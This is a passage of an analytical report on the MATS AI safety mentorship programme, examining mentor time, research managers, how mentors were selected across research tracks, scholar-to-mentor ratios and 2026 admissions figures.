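The number of scholars who preferred their peers is encouraging for programmes with few mentors, but mentors had selected these peers from a large pool and kept them supplied with research problems. A scholar who valued the cohort most could also still gain more from an extra hour with her mentor than from one with her peers, which is the comparison that matters for a shortage.

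Several scholars wanted more supervision. One wrote that their mentor knew the project only at a high level. This scholar liked the freedom but would have preferred more involvement, and got the help they needed from another scholar and a research manager, a staff member who checked in with scholars every week. Another scholar, who worked remotely, met their mentor once a week for 20 to 30 minutes towards the end, mostly to report on progress. They did the project largely alone, with help from others. A third found that the research direction was left open and that they were mostly on their own with it. Even a scholar who was pleased with her mentor's advice wished the mentor had had more time to give.

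Rocket and colleagues chose these comments to illustrate different levels of satisfaction, so the comments don't show how common the problem was. But they describe the kind of help that is hardest to replace. One of the more satisfied scholars had a mentor who read their updates every day and sent new ideas several times a week. Another said their work would have been far less valuable without their mentor's advice on research directions.

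More stipends would not have helped the scholars who felt alone with their projects. Mentor time could limit what scholars learned even while money limited how many there were. MATS seems to have recognised this, explaining on Manifund that it kept streams with less engaged mentors small unless the applicants seemed particularly self-directed. That rule also makes the unfilled places harder to interpret, because some mentors may have received fewer scholars than they requested for reasons unrelated to money.

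It is unclear how much the scholars' judgement improved. They rated their own research taste at the start and end of the programme, on a scale where 8 meant they could typically find and pursue fruitful directions independently. Their ratings rose by an average of 1.35 points, compared with 1.93 for their knowledge of the main research agendas in AI safety. Halfway through, mentors gave them an average of 7.2 for taste. There was no comparison group, and scholars may simply have felt more confident after ten weeks of research. A gain of about a point is plausible after one project, but it suggests that many scholars would still need someone to help them choose the next one.

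### When money stopped being the limit

While preparing its summer 2024 cohort, MATS again expected less funding than it wanted. It had published a list of mentors and told donors on Manifund that it hoped to announce more once it had confirmed additional money. Some mentors were apparently waiting for funds.

MATS's funding position had changed by the time readers were discussing the winter report. In a reply below the post by Rocket and colleagues, the organisers wrote that funding was not currently a bottleneck for their summer plans, and that they hoped it would not be one the following winter either. More money might still have added scholars, because MATS had made its summer plans when it expected to be short of money and may not have had enough for every mentor it might have accepted.

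In the same discussion, the organisers called the availability of mentors a limiting constraint in AI governance. They had approached 25 researchers in governance, policy and national security, asked them to tell others, and received seven further expressions of interest. Interpretability, by contrast, still attracted the most interest from both potential mentors and applicants, and MATS intended to reduce its share of the programme. An interpretability researcher who wanted to mentor could therefore be left out because MATS preferred a different mix of topics, even if it had the money.

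The relief did not last long. In late 2024, while raising money for summer 2025, MATS's co-executive director Ryan Kidd told potential donors that MATS would love to add interested mentors and scholars, at a cost of $35,000 per scholar.

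## Research managers at MATS

A mentor who hands the routine part of supervision to someone else may have time for another scholar, so a programme could grow without finding new mentors. Since winter 2023–24, MATS has tried this with its research managers, who check in with scholars every week and keep the mentor informed. Most scholars and mentors liked the arrangement. But mentors typically gained only a few hours by their own estimates, and there is little sign that they used the time to take on more scholars.

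### Scholar Support

Before it had research managers, MATS had a team of coaches called Scholar Support. In summer 2023 there were five of them, and any scholar could book a private meeting about planning a project, getting more done, choosing a career or communicating with a mentor. Rocket, Gil and colleagues explain the reasons for the service in their report on that summer. Mentors often had only one or two hours a week, which left little time for anything but the technical side of the research. A good researcher may also be no better than anyone else at giving career advice or helping someone who procrastinates. Scholars also had a reason to hide their problems from mentors, because they would need a mentor's endorsement for an extension, so the coaches did not tell mentors what they heard.

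Of the 60 scholars, 49 booked at least one meeting and 35 booked more than one. Ten scholars used half of the 160 hours spent with the coaches, averaging eight hours each over the eight-week programme, while the other 39 averaged about two. In written feedback, scholars most often mentioned help with career planning and with deciding which task to do first. MATS also asked scholars how much of this help their mentor could have given with more time. Half said some of it, 35 per cent said little or none, and 15 per cent said nearly all.

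The staff saw gaps in this arrangement. Coaches did not usually meet mentors, so they might not know what a mentor wanted from a project, or that the mentor had changed direction halfway through the summer. Two scholars with the same mentor could see different coaches, so if both were stuck because the mentor answered messages late, neither coach would notice the pattern. The service also reached only people who asked for help, and a scholar who has spent three weeks on an uninformative experiment may not know that she needs any. By the end of the summer, Rocket and colleagues found it plausible that strict confidentiality towards mentors "leaves too much value on the table".

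### The pilot with Ethan Perez

That autumn, during the extension phase, MATS's programme coordinator in London tried a different arrangement with Ethan Perez, a mentor who works at Anthropic. Every one of Perez's scholars had to attend a weekly check-in with a member of MATS's staff, who asked each of them the same four questions. Rocket and colleagues list them:

- How is the project going?
- What are the main bottlenecks?
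- Has anything changed in how much computing power the scholar uses or needs?
- Does the scholar have any feedback for Perez?

The manager condensed the answers into a weekly report for Perez. Scholars edited these reports before he saw them, so they regained some of the control they had lost when the old confidentiality rule ended.

Suppose three of a mentor's five scholars say in the same week that they are waiting for access to a model. If the mentor reads this in the report, he can sort out the access in one message beforehand instead of spending the first ten minutes of three meetings on the same problem. He can then use the half-hour he has saved to discuss results. He may also learn things nobody would have told him in person, such as that his comments on drafts arrive too late to be useful.

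Perez said the notes were adding "almost all of the value of my 1:1 check-ins", and wished that MATS had started sooner. But he is only one mentor, and his scholars were already several months into their research. Rocket and colleagues do not say whether he held fewer or shorter check-ins as a result, which would affect how many scholars he could take.

MATS made research management the standard for the winter 2023–24 programme. One of the managers who had worked with Perez later said research management helped more than Scholar Support because staff met every scholar in a stream instead of waiting for scholars to bring them problems. MATS kept a separate community manager for emotional support and conflicts, including those with mentors, so scholars could still talk to someone outside the research.

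### What a mentor can hand over

One mentor that winter was short of time and had a scholar with several reports to write for MATS. The research manager knew what the reports should look like and helped with the structure, so the mentor only had to think about the content. The manager also passed on small doubts and dissatisfactions, which the mentor could deal with at the next meeting. The mentor thought they would otherwise have noticed these much later or not at all.

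Cameron Holmes, a research manager in MATS's London office in 2025, gives a fuller list of tasks in *About my Job*. For scholars, he set weekly goals, discussed planned experiments, commented on drafts, helped with job applications and fixed problems with computing accounts. For mentors, he summarised progress and helped scholars prepare to present their results. He says the purpose is to let the mentor and scholar focus on research while the manager handles the rest.

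The table sorts a mentor's tasks by whether a manager can do them, based on what Holmes and the winter mentors describe.

| Task | Can a research manager take it over? |
|---|---|
| Setting weekly goals and checking on them | Yes |
| Preparing the scholar's questions for the mentor | Yes |
| Structure of plans, reports and grant applications | Yes, though the mentor still has to check the content |
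| Careers, wellbeing and conflicts between scholars | Yes, and often better than the mentor |
| Reviewing or debugging code | Only with an engineering background |
| Challenging a research plan | Partly; anyone can ask a good question, but it takes expertise to judge the answer |
| Choosing the problem, interpreting results, abandoning a dead end | Only with research experience, preferably in the same area |

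Holmes did not come from a research career. He studied aerospace engineering and then spent ten years as a technical product manager in finance. He found that he could often be useful without understanding a project deeply, because he could still ask about priorities, collaborators and uncertainties.

A research manager's questions help up to a point. Suppose a scholar has found the part of a language model that carries the fact that Michael Jordan played basketball, and now wants to spend three weeks repeating the experiment for other athletes. If a manager asks what she expects to learn, she may realise that it isn't much. But if she says confidently that it would make a good paper, a manager from outside the field can't tell that plenty of similar papers already exist. He may even make things worse by helping her carry out a bad plan efficiently. Holmes similarly warns that too much support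 and too little criticism early in a project can lead a scholar into uninformative experiments.

Some managers advise on research, which Holmes calls "pseudo-mentorship". He says there is more room for it during the extension, but that scholars get such guidance mainly from their mentors. When MATS's managers each divided 15 points among their skills, Holmes gave six to managing people and four to supervising research. Others divided their points very differently, so how much a mentor can delegate depends on which manager the stream gets.

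### What scholars and mentors reported

At the end of the winter 2023–24 programme, 56 scholars completed MATS's final survey, and 92 per cent of them had met a research manager at least once. Rocket and colleagues do not say how many mentors answered the questions about managers, but mentors valued the service at $88,000 in total and about $5,900 on average, which implies 15 answers. The results cover all research areas, not just interpretability.

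| | Scholars | Mentors |
|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | about 56 | about 15 |
| Likelihood of recommending research management, mean | 7.9 out of 10 | 7.7 out of 10 |
| Productive hours gained in ten weeks, median | 10 | 4 |
| Productive hours gained in ten weeks, mean | 21 | 8.9 |
| Productive hours gained in ten weeks, total | 1,200 | 130 |
| Grant of equal value, median | $1,000 | $3,000 |
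| Grant of equal value, mean | $1,711 | $5,900 |

For the last two rows, MATS asked people how large a grant they would have wanted in place of all their research management that winter. The means are well above the medians because a few people valued the service much more than most did.

The mentors' ratings averaged 7.7, but there was some disagreement. MATS also calculated a net promoter score, which is the percentage of people who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 6 or below. The mentors' score was +7, which with about 15 answers means that only one more mentor answered 9 or 10 than answered 6 or below. Even so, all but one wanted to continue with the same research manager, and the remaining mentor wanted to try a different one.

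MATS then asked mentors whether they could and would have done the manager's work themselves. All of them thought they could have provided some of the value, but 57 per cent said they would probably not have spent the time. Another 36 per cent said they probably would have, and 7 per cent were almost certain they would. These percentages fit 14 answers, split eight, five and one.

So in more than half of these streams, the managers mostly gave scholars help they would otherwise have gone without. That is good for the scholars, but it doesn't free the mentors' time, because those mentors would not have done the work. The other six mentors would probably have had to do it themselves.

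When asked to compare their manager with what their mentor might have done, 7 per cent of scholars thought the mentor would have stepped in and done it better. One experienced researcher who worked alone did not need anyone to keep them on track and thought the meetings were mostly not a great use of time. Others were more enthusiastic. One wished they had had a research manager during their PhD, and another thought it crazy that they had none outside the programme.

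The most common reservation, raised by 40 per cent of mentors with a research manager (about six people), was that the manager could have more research experience. Almost none wanted more of the manager's time. Mentors seem to have had enough help with planning and organisation, but some would have liked help with the research itself.

### Whether the saved hours made places

If another scholar had needed the two hours a week that the median scholar received, an extra place would have cost a mentor 20 hours over the ten weeks:

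2 hours × 10 weeks = 20 hours per place

4 hours saved by the median mentor ÷ 20 = 0.2 places

130 hours saved by all mentors ÷ 20 = 6.5 places

In a cohort of 63, 6.5 more places would be an increase of about 10 per cent. However, the 130 hours were spread across about 15 mentors, each of whom would have to save about 20 hours to take one more scholar. As the median was four hours, at least eight of the 15 saved four or fewer. The other seven saved roughly 100 hours or more between them, an average of at least 14. At most six of them can have saved 20 hours, and possibly none did. The managers therefore freed enough time for between zero and six more scholars.

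The result depends on how much of a mentor's time each scholar takes. If a scholar takes the mean of three hours a week instead of the median of two, the total falls to 4.3 places. Nanda's meetings with pairs take nine hours per scholar over 12 weeks, so for a mentor who works the same way, four saved hours would be almost half a place. Mentors who share a stream could also pool the hours they save.

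However many hours mentors gained, the extra time probably did not enlarge the winter cohort. Most mentors already had fewer scholars than they had asked for because MATS could not fund more, so a few extra hours did not let them take on another. They could give the time to their existing scholars or to their own research. Rocket and colleagues made the same point, and expected research managers to raise the number of scholars per mentor in later, better-funded cohorts, when more mentors would be at their limit. With money short, employing research managers may even have reduced the number of places, if donors would have let MATS spend the managers' salaries on stipends instead.

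Productive hours are also an imperfect measure of how much supervision the managers freed. MATS asked mentors how many more productive hours they had because of research management, and a mentor can gain those without supervising any less. If a scholar comes better prepared to a meeting that still lasts an hour, the mentor might count half an hour gained, but she would have no extra time for anyone else. Managers can also increase a mentor's workload. One mentor replaced group meetings with individual ones after the manager reported that scholars would prefer them. This may well have been an improvement, but individual meetings usually take more of a mentor's time.

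The scholars' answers show how rough such estimates are. MATS asked them how many productive hours research management had gained them and by what percentage it had increased what they accomplished, and considered the two questions functionally similar. The median answers were ten hours and 10 per cent, but ten hours is only 2.5 per cent of the 400 hours in ten 40-hour weeks. Perhaps scholars thought that a manager had helped them work on the right things, which would raise their output without adding hours. In that case, counting hours leaves out most of the benefit. Some people reported no additional hours but still put a positive dollar value on the service.

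Recording mentors' hours in streams with and without a manager would be more informative, as would asking each mentor before the programme how many scholars they would accept in either case. MATS does not appear to have published such a comparison. A senior research manager at MATS later gave a different estimate of the benefit, based on scholars' reports that they got 18 per cent more done on average because of research management. At that rate, a manager with about six scholars would add roughly as much output as one more scholar (6 × 18% = 108%). He thought it plausible but not obvious that the figures could be taken at face value. If they can, managers increase a cohort's research output even when they don't make the cohort larger.

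### Should scholars write their own reports?

A reader of the winter report worried that managers might do too much for scholars. Researchers have to keep supervisors and collaborators informed throughout their careers, and the reader thought scholars should get used to this during the programme. Managers could write the weekly reports at first, then help scholars write their own as the programme went on.

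A MATS staff member agreed that communicating with a supervisor was an important skill, but said it had to compete with others for scholars' time. Scholars have only ten weeks for a research project, and they could learn this skill elsewhere, whereas technical mentoring of the kind MATS offers is harder to find. The staff member suggested a workshop towards the end of the main programme, or practice during the extension, when scholars are supposed to become more independent anyway.

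The reply is convincing if the report is mainly a matter of presentation. But writing a useful report also gives a scholar practice in research judgement, because she has to decide which of the week's results matter, what she is unsure about and what she needs from her mentor. If the manager does this for her, the mentor saves time but she loses some of that practice, which matters if the aim is to train people who can later work without supervision.

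The two approaches can be combined if the manager asks the four questions and the scholar writes down the answers, which would take the scholar perhaps 20 minutes a week. MATS seems to have moved partly in this direction. One manager who used to write reports for Perez said he also spent a fair amount of time helping people prepare for meetings with their supervisors. In 2025, Holmes helped scholars work out what they needed from the mentor, then tidied up the meeting notes for the mentor to read.

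### The role in 2026

Research management is now a standard part of the programme. MATS promised every scholar in summer 2026 a dedicated research manager, along with a stipend, housing and a compute budget. Each scholar is assigned a particular manager, who may also manage other scholars.

The number of scholars per manager varies a lot. According to MATS's job advertisement *Senior Research Manager* (2026), a senior manager initially leads three or four managers, and the team supports between 20 and 64 scholars. If the senior manager supports none directly, that could mean anywhere from five scholars per manager (20 ÷ 4) to 21 (64 ÷ 3). The colleague who estimated the 18 per cent benefit assumed six.

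Holmes met with each scholar for about half an hour a week and spent about an hour on follow-up, though the follow-up time varied. At 1.5 hours per scholar, six scholars take nine hours a week and 21 take more than 31. A manager with 21 scholars would have little time left for mentors or for MATS's internal projects, which many managers also work on. Some scholars want only a quick weekly check-in, so a large group may be workable if it includes enough of them.

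The summer 2026 cohort was to have 120 scholars and 100 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. It would need 20 managers if each had six scholars, or about eight if each had 16, not counting scholars in the extension. The ratio of scholars to mentors also affects what a manager can do. In the Perez pilot, one manager saw all of one mentor's scholars and could spot problems they shared. If mentors have little more than one scholar each, a manager with 12 scholars may have to keep up with ten mentors. The real number is probably lower, since many mentors work in teams that share scholars. But a manager with more mentors has to learn more research agendas and write more separate reports, and each report saves less time.

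Mentors may not have much routine work left to hand over. A research manager who had worked in the London office for about six months wrote in 2026 that, by default, scholars and mentors meet for 30 minutes a week and discuss only the past week's research and the next week's tasks, while the manager handles everything else. MATS's *Summer 2025* told applicants to expect at least an hour a week, with more frequent contact on Slack. The difference could be due to the office, the phase of the programme or scholars getting less time than MATS promises.

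If the 30-minute default is common, a scholar takes up six hours of a mentor's meeting time over 12 weeks, and nearly all of that is supervision that needs a researcher. More managers could still help scholars use the half-hour well, but managers would have to give research advice themselves to free up much more of the mentor's time.

### A shortage of managers

Research management "seems to be a substantial bottleneck", according to 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026). The job requires some familiarity with AI safety research, management experience and good interpersonal skills. People with that familiarity who care about the field's impact usually want to do research themselves rather than manage someone else's.

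The evidence for this shortage is thinner than it may look. 80,000 Hours wrote the article after a conversation with Ryan Kidd, who needs to hire managers at MATS, although it adds that his views match what it hears from other leaders in the field. Others who call research managers a bottleneck also cite Kidd. MATS recruits managers on a rolling basis, which suggests it struggles to find enough of them, but a programme that grows every year would have vacancies anyway. There are no public figures on how many qualified people apply or how long posts stay empty.

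MATS competes for managers with other employers. Holmes left to become a research manager at the UK's AI Security Institute, though another MATS manager describes the role there as significantly different. Another advertisement, *Research Manager, AI Governance*, offered a part-time, fixed-term post in London in 2026, with eight to 14 scholars and a full-time equivalent salary of £58,500 to £70,000. That manager would give feedback on methods and project direction, so a job with the same title can include much of the work MATS leaves to mentors.

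How hard it is to find research managers depends on how much they need to know about research. 80,000 Hours writes that they often don't need to be great researchers, and that project managers, people managers and executive coaches can all do the job well. Some of MATS's own managers have put more weight on expertise. They wrote in a recruitment post that being friendly and supportive isn't enough without any technical background, and that many of them have advanced technical degrees.

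After the winter 2023–24 survey, MATS planned to hire three or four more managers and to make research experience a key factor in choosing them. The current requirements are looser. *Research Manager* (2026), MATS's advertisement for posts starting in January 2027, asks for two to five years' experience in some combination of project management, people management, research, policy work and mentoring. A PhD or similar research experience is desirable but not essential. MATS may have learned that research experience matters less than the winter mentors thought, or it may not have found enough people who have it. Pay in Berkeley is $130,000 to $180,000 a year, less than some candidates could earn at a large technology company.

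MATS can choose from far more people if it hires research managers without a research background, but these managers can take over only the routine part of supervision. Managers with a research background could do more of the mentor's job, but there are few of them, and some would otherwise have become mentors.

One proposal is to hire researchers as managers for a single cohort. In May 2026, a researcher who had managed six groups in another AI safety fellowship argued that a three-month contract could do more for a junior researcher's career than another three months of their own research. Someone who manages five groups sees five projects succeed or fail in that time, while a participant would need more than a year to see as many. The manager also gets to know five mentors and 15 to 20 trainees. He advised people to publish a first-author paper first, and acknowledged that they would make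 no progress on their own research while managing and might find the work emotionally tiring. He said he was pointing out advantages that people overlook, not trying to make a fair comparison.

The argument fits Nanda's view that research taste develops slowly because each project gives so little feedback. A manager who sees why five projects went well or badly might learn faster, though probably less from each project than the people who made the decisions. Such contracts could therefore help train future mentors as well as fill vacancies. The disadvantage for the programme is turnover. One winter scholar found it very useful that their manager knew how people in earlier cohorts had fared, and a manager on a first three-month contract would not know that.

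## How MATS chose mentors from 2024 to 2026

For winter 2024–25, MATS planned a cohort of 80 scholars and received applications from 87 would-be mentors, who expected to take about 223 scholars between them. It accepted fewer than half of them, and turned down 17 of the 24 who worked on interpretability. The cohort still ended up three scholars short of the plan because MATS had trouble adding mentors and scholars late in the process.

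The figure of 223 is probably more realistic than the maximums mentors had named a year earlier, because MATS added up how many scholars each candidate expected to accept on average. The total comes to about 2.6 scholars per candidate.

### Twelve advisers

In summer 2023, MATS's executive chose the mentors. According to Rocket and colleagues, it considered how much a candidate's research might reduce the risk of catastrophe, what the field could learn from exploring it, the candidate's experience, what they would do without MATS, and how supporting them would shape the wider field. But MATS's staff are not experts in every area of AI safety, so for winter 2024–25 they asked outside researchers to rate the candidates.

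MATS listed about 100 possible advisers, invited about 30, and got the 12 who were available. These advisers came from AI companies' safety teams, research non-profits, policy think tanks and grantmakers. They rated mentor candidates from 1 to 10 and could also recommend how many scholars each candidate should have. Most advisers rated only people in areas they knew. All but one candidate got at least three ratings, and the median candidate got four.

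That makes roughly 350 ratings, or 29 per adviser. If each took 15 minutes (a guess), the panel spent about 87 hours on them. A year before, the median scholar had reported two hours of supervision a week. At that rate, 87 hours is enough to supervise four scholars for ten weeks.

MATS then averaged the ratings, accounting for the advisers' confidence and any conflicts of interest. It generally accepted everyone who averaged 7 or more. It also took some candidates between 5 and 7 to widen the range of research and offset possible biases in the panel. A governance researcher with a 5.5 could therefore get in ahead of an interpretability researcher with a 6.5. The number of scholars each mentor received depended on the advisers' ratings and recommendations and, for returning mentors, on what research managers and former scholars thought of them.

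MATS chose the cut-offs partly to end up with about 80 scholars. With money for 120, it might have accepted every mentor rated above 6. The number of "highly rated" mentors therefore depends partly on the budget, as does the number of "qualified" applicants.

One reader objected that outsiders could not judge the process from a summary of the advisers' backgrounds. MATS had promised the advisers anonymity, but later named ten of the 12 and said the other two had asked not to be named. The ten include Neel Nanda, Ethan Perez and Lee Sharkey, who had all mentored for MATS. MATS ignored any ratings advisers gave themselves, but established mentors were still judging newcomers who would compete with them for scholars. Established mentors are also best placed to know who supervises well, and there is no public evidence that they favoured their own kind of work.

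### Seven of 24

MATS sorted mentors into five tracks. The oversight and control track covers supervising AI systems and limiting the harm they could do. The evaluations track covers testing what AI systems can do, and the AI agency track is mostly theory about systems that pursue goals. The shares and ratios in the table are calculated from MATS's counts.

| Track | Applied to mentor | Accepted | Share accepted | Scholars | Scholars per mentor |
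|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% | 24 | 2.2 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% | 17 | 2.1 |
| Governance and strategy | 15 | 6 | 40% | 8 | 1.3 |
| AI agency | 15 | 6 | 40% | 10 | 1.7 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% | 18 | 2.6 |
| All tracks | 86 | 38 | 44% | 77 | 2.0 |

(The tracks add up to 86 candidates, one fewer than the total MATS reports.)

Outside interpretability, MATS accepted 31 of 62 candidates, exactly half. At that rate it would have taken 12 interpretability mentors instead of seven.

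MATS had already planned to reduce interpretability from 44 per cent of scholars' research in winter 2023–24 to 35 per cent the following summer, and to raise oversight and control from 17 to 27 per cent. It based these targets on the available mentors and its own research priorities. By winter 2024–25, only 23 per cent of scholars had an interpretability mentor. The number of interpretability scholars fell from about 28 to 18, while the whole cohort grew from 63 to 77. Some of this fall may be due to a change in what MATS counted, since the earlier figure is based on research topics and the later one on the mentor's track.

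The reasoning behind such targets dates to at least 2023, when Rocket and colleagues described a "portfolio approach" to choosing mentors. Nobody knows which research will make AI safer, so MATS backs several kinds in case some fail. Under this policy, MATS may pass over a good mentor in a crowded area for a somewhat weaker one in a neglected area.

It is hard to tell how many of the 17 rejections were due to this policy. If MATS kept to its rule of thumb, it accepted everyone with an average rating above 7, so all 17 were rated below that. The wish for variety could have decided only the cases between 5 and 7, and MATS has not published how many interpretability candidates were in that range. Ignorance of interpretability probably doesn't explain the low ratings, because six of the 12 advisers worked on it. But MATS wanted the advisers' views on research directions as well as on people,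 so an adviser who thought there were already enough interpretability projects could have given a good supervisor a 6.

If portfolio policy was the main reason, MATS could have trained more interpretability researchers by accepting more of the mentors who applied, provided it had the money. At the average of 2.6 scholars each, the 17 rejected candidates would have offered about 43 places. Even if half of them were unsuitable, the rest could have more than doubled the number of interpretability scholars. If the advisers instead had real doubts about how well these candidates would supervise, interpretability was short of good mentors despite the many volunteers.

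The seven accepted mentors averaged 2.6 scholars each, compared with 1.9 in the other tracks. MATS may have preferred to concentrate interpretability scholars with a few mentors it trusted, or one large stream might account for the whole difference. Nanda's cohorts averaged about eight scholars in this period. If he was one of the seven and took eight of the 18 scholars, the other six mentors had ten, or 1.7 each.

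### Three scholars short

Some accepted mentors took fewer scholars than MATS offered them. MATS gave the spare places to other mentors and added people from its waiting list, but still reached only 77. It also made room for one very prominent researcher who came forward after MATS had expected the numbers to be settled.

A mentor might turn down a place because she has less time than she thought, or because she has already taken every applicant she wanted. Only the first is a shortage of mentor time. MATS doesn't say how often either happened.

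If the budget did cover the planned 80 scholars, money was not the limit at that point. Paying for an 81st would have added nobody, though one more acceptable mentor might have. But MATS had turned down almost 50 candidates, and it could probably have filled the three places, less than 4 per cent of the cohort, by accepting someone with a lower rating. Timing may also have mattered, as a researcher who gets an offer from the waiting list weeks after the first round may have made other plans.

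MATS lacked mentors whom its advisers rated highly enough, and its cutoff depended partly on how many scholars it could afford. Kidd has since argued that strong mentors seem much rarer than strong scholars. He may be right, but the ratings alone aren't enough to show it. A better test would compare how well scholars did under mentors rated between 5 and 7 and under mentors rated above 7. If both groups of scholars did equally well, the cutoff was too high and good mentors were more common than the ratings suggest. MATS accepted some mentors rated between 5 and 7, so it should have the data, but it does not appear to have published a comparison.

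The supply of willing mentors kept growing. For summer 2025, MATS had 115 candidates and ended up with 57 mentors. For winter 2026, it reported accepting 27 per cent of mentor applicants, down from 100 per cent in summer 2022. If it took about as many mentors that winter as in the previous summer, more than 200 people had applied. Some of the newer candidates may have had little experience, and applying did not commit them to weekly meetings. Still, MATS turned down enough applicants that it had some choice about how many mentors to use.

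### From four scholars per mentor to little more than one

The applicant count for summer 2026 comes from a MATS selection analysis dated 10 May 2026, which needs some caution. The analysis names no author or publisher and is not on MATS's main website. Whoever wrote it almost certainly worked at or for MATS, because they had anonymised application records, mentors' ratings and a survey of former scholars, and recommended changes to the next round of admissions. It is unclear whether MATS approved the conclusions. The numbers also do not always agree. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* has 804 people reaching the last stage of admissions, while *B2 — Stream–applicant matching* has 1,059.

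The total number of applicants is less doubtful, and the analysis gives the same approximate cohort size as MATS's own page for summer 2026.

| Cohort | Applicants | Scholars | Mentors | Scholars per mentor | Applicants per place | Applicants per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 461 | 60 | 15 | 4.0 | 8 | 31 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 429 | 63 | 20 or 23 | 3.2 or 2.7 | 7 | 21 or 19 |
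| Winter 2024–25 | – | 77 | 38 | 2.0 | – | – |
| Summer 2025 | about 2,300 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 | 23 | 40 |
| Summer 2026 | 2,203 | 120 (planned) | 100 (planned) | 1.2 | 18 | 22 |

The applicant number for summer 2025 is an estimate. MATS reported accepting 4.3 per cent of everyone who completed the first stage that summer, and dividing the 98 people accepted by 0.043 gives about 2,300. The table omits summer 2024 because MATS listed its 39 mentors before settling the final numbers, and winter 2026 because MATS's *Winter 2026* gives no counts.

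Between summer 2023 and summer 2026, the number of scholars doubled while the number of mentors rose almost sevenfold. The ratio of scholars to mentors had been even higher at the start, at 4.4, when MATS's *Summer 2022* counted 31 scholars and seven mentors. Applicants per place more than doubled after 2023, but applicants per mentor fell from 31 to 22. The typical mentor seems to have had less to do, whereas one would expect every mentor to have a full stream if mentors had been the scarcest input throughout. If the 100 mentors of 2026 wanted 2.6 scholars each, as the mentor candidates of winter 2024–25 did, they would have had room for about 260.

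The applicant numbers are not quite comparable either. In summer 2023, most mentors set demanding questions and tasks in the application. By autumn 2026, according to MATS, the first application took only one or two hours, so more people with a passing interest probably applied.

Co-mentoring makes the fall in the ratio look steeper than it was. In summer 2026, researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and other organisations proposed projects to a common group of scholars in a large stream called the "megastream". Each project had one primary mentor, who made the main decisions, and some had co-mentors who came to meetings as needed. A scholar with a primary mentor and two co-mentors might add three people to the mentor count but get most of her supervision from one.

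MATS may also have changed how it counts mentors. When it reported the number of scholars per mentor for winter 2024–25, it counted two people who shared scholars as one mentor. If the 100 mentors of 2026 all worked in pairs, that method would give 50 mentors with 2.4 scholars each, slightly more than in winter 2024–25. Not all of them did, so the ratio under the old method was between 1.2 and 2.4, unless many worked in larger teams. The number of scholars per mentor could therefore have fallen by about 40 to 70 per cent since 2023.

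The ratio also leaves out scholars on extensions. After summer 2025, MATS reported that 75 of the 98 scholars were staying for a six-month extension. That is an average of 1.3 for each of the 57 mentors, many of whom may also have taken new scholars in January. In 2026 MATS moved from two cohorts a year to three. A mentor who takes one new scholar from each cohort, and keeps each for a six-month extension, will usually have two or three at once.

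### Admissions in 2026

With 2,200 applicants, choosing scholars could take up much of the time mentors had for supervising them. Up to summer 2025, each stream reviewed its own applicants. MATS's *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* explains that MATS added some central review for winter 2026. MATS then made the first stages fully central for that summer.

Applicants first described their background and chose broad research areas. A language model rejected 212 people who clearly fell below a minimum standard. Language models then scored the remaining 1,991 against written criteria, and 1,187 of them did not advance. The other 804 applied to individual streams, whose mentors could interview them or set them a task. The streams ranked 189 people they would accept, of whom 126 got an offer and 63 went on a waiting list.

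The central stages removed about 1,400 applicants before any stream had to look at them. If each would otherwise have applied to three streams, and each stream had spent ten minutes on the application (both figures are guesses), this saved 700 hours, or seven hours for each of the 100 mentors. That is as much time as seven weekly meetings with a scholar.

The central score may have screened out some applicants who were well suited to interpretability. In empirical research, the area that includes most interpretability streams, it gave 50 per cent of the weight to research skills, 35 per cent to technical ability and 15 per cent to soft skills. Mathematics made up a fifth of technical ability, so it counted for only 7 per cent of the total. On a ten-point scale, an applicant who scored 9 in mathematics would finish 0.35 points ahead of an otherwise identical applicant who scored 4.

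The interpretability mentors seem to have cared much more about mathematics. In MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, the mathematics score best separated the applicants whom interpretability streams ranked from those they did not. This result comes from 325 applicants with complete scores, at most 41 of whom were ranked, and it excludes Nanda's stream. In the written summary, control streams put a strongly negative weight on mathematics, but in the accompanying table the weight is small and positive, so the tables are a safer guide.

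The same table allows a rough comparison of how crowded each area was.

| Research area | Streams | Applicants | Applicants per stream | Ranked | Share ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8 | 604 | 76 | 41 | 6.8% |
| Dangerous capability evaluations | 11 | 699 | 64 | 60 | 8.6% |
| Control and oversight | 13 | 627 | 48 | 59 | 9.4% |

Interpretability had the most applicants per stream, and its mentors ranked the smallest share of them. The true number of applications per stream was higher in all three areas, because people could apply to several streams and the table counts them once per area. Streams also differ in how many mentors they have, but the comparison suggests that interpretability places were harder to get than others, even when MATS as a whole had almost as many mentors as scholars. MATS may have caused some of this competition itself, since it decides how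 many interpretability mentors to accept.

After the central stages, the eight interpretability streams still had 604 applicants to review. At ten minutes each, that would take about 100 hours, or more than 12 hours per stream. Each stream also received recommendations from a language model on which applicants to consider. According to MATS, streams almost never ranked applicants the model had marked for rejection, but they ranked only about 3 per cent of those it had recommended. A mentor could probably skip the applicants marked for rejection, but would still have to review about 33 recommended applicants for each one she wanted.

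The central score was a fair but far from perfect guide to what mentors wanted. Among empirical applicants who reached the streams, an applicant ranked by at least one stream had a higher score than an unranked applicant 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. MATS also let through 118 people, apparently despite low scores, and streams ranked 11 per cent of them. If mentors would have ranked half that share of the 1,187 people who failed the second stage, the screen removed about 65 applicants they would have wanted. MATS may have picked the 118 for other strengths, in which case the number would be smaller.

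There is no sign yet that central review has led to better scholars. From summer 2024 to winter 2026, mentors' average rating of their scholars stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10, and the summer 2026 cohort had no ratings when the analysis appeared. The stable average is weak evidence that the programme still had enough good applicants as it added mentors, since ratings would probably have fallen otherwise. But the new mentors may have had lower standards.

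The waiting list is more direct evidence that good applicants were left over. Each of the 63 people on it had at least one stream willing to take them. When the analysis appeared, 108 people had accepted an offer, about 12 short of the 120 MATS planned. If all 12 came from the waiting list, about 50 people mentors had found acceptable did not get a place. The figures don't show whether those mentors had no more time or MATS had no more places.

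Mentors have also shared the work of selection. In the megastream, one application covered the whole group of mentors, and MATS's *Autumn 2026* describes the same arrangement for Anthropic's stream. Arthur Conmy, who runs a separate interpretability stream, planned to interview people from Nanda's research sprint whom Nanda could not take on. Nanda has already seen their research, so Conmy can probably learn more about them from him than from most application forms.

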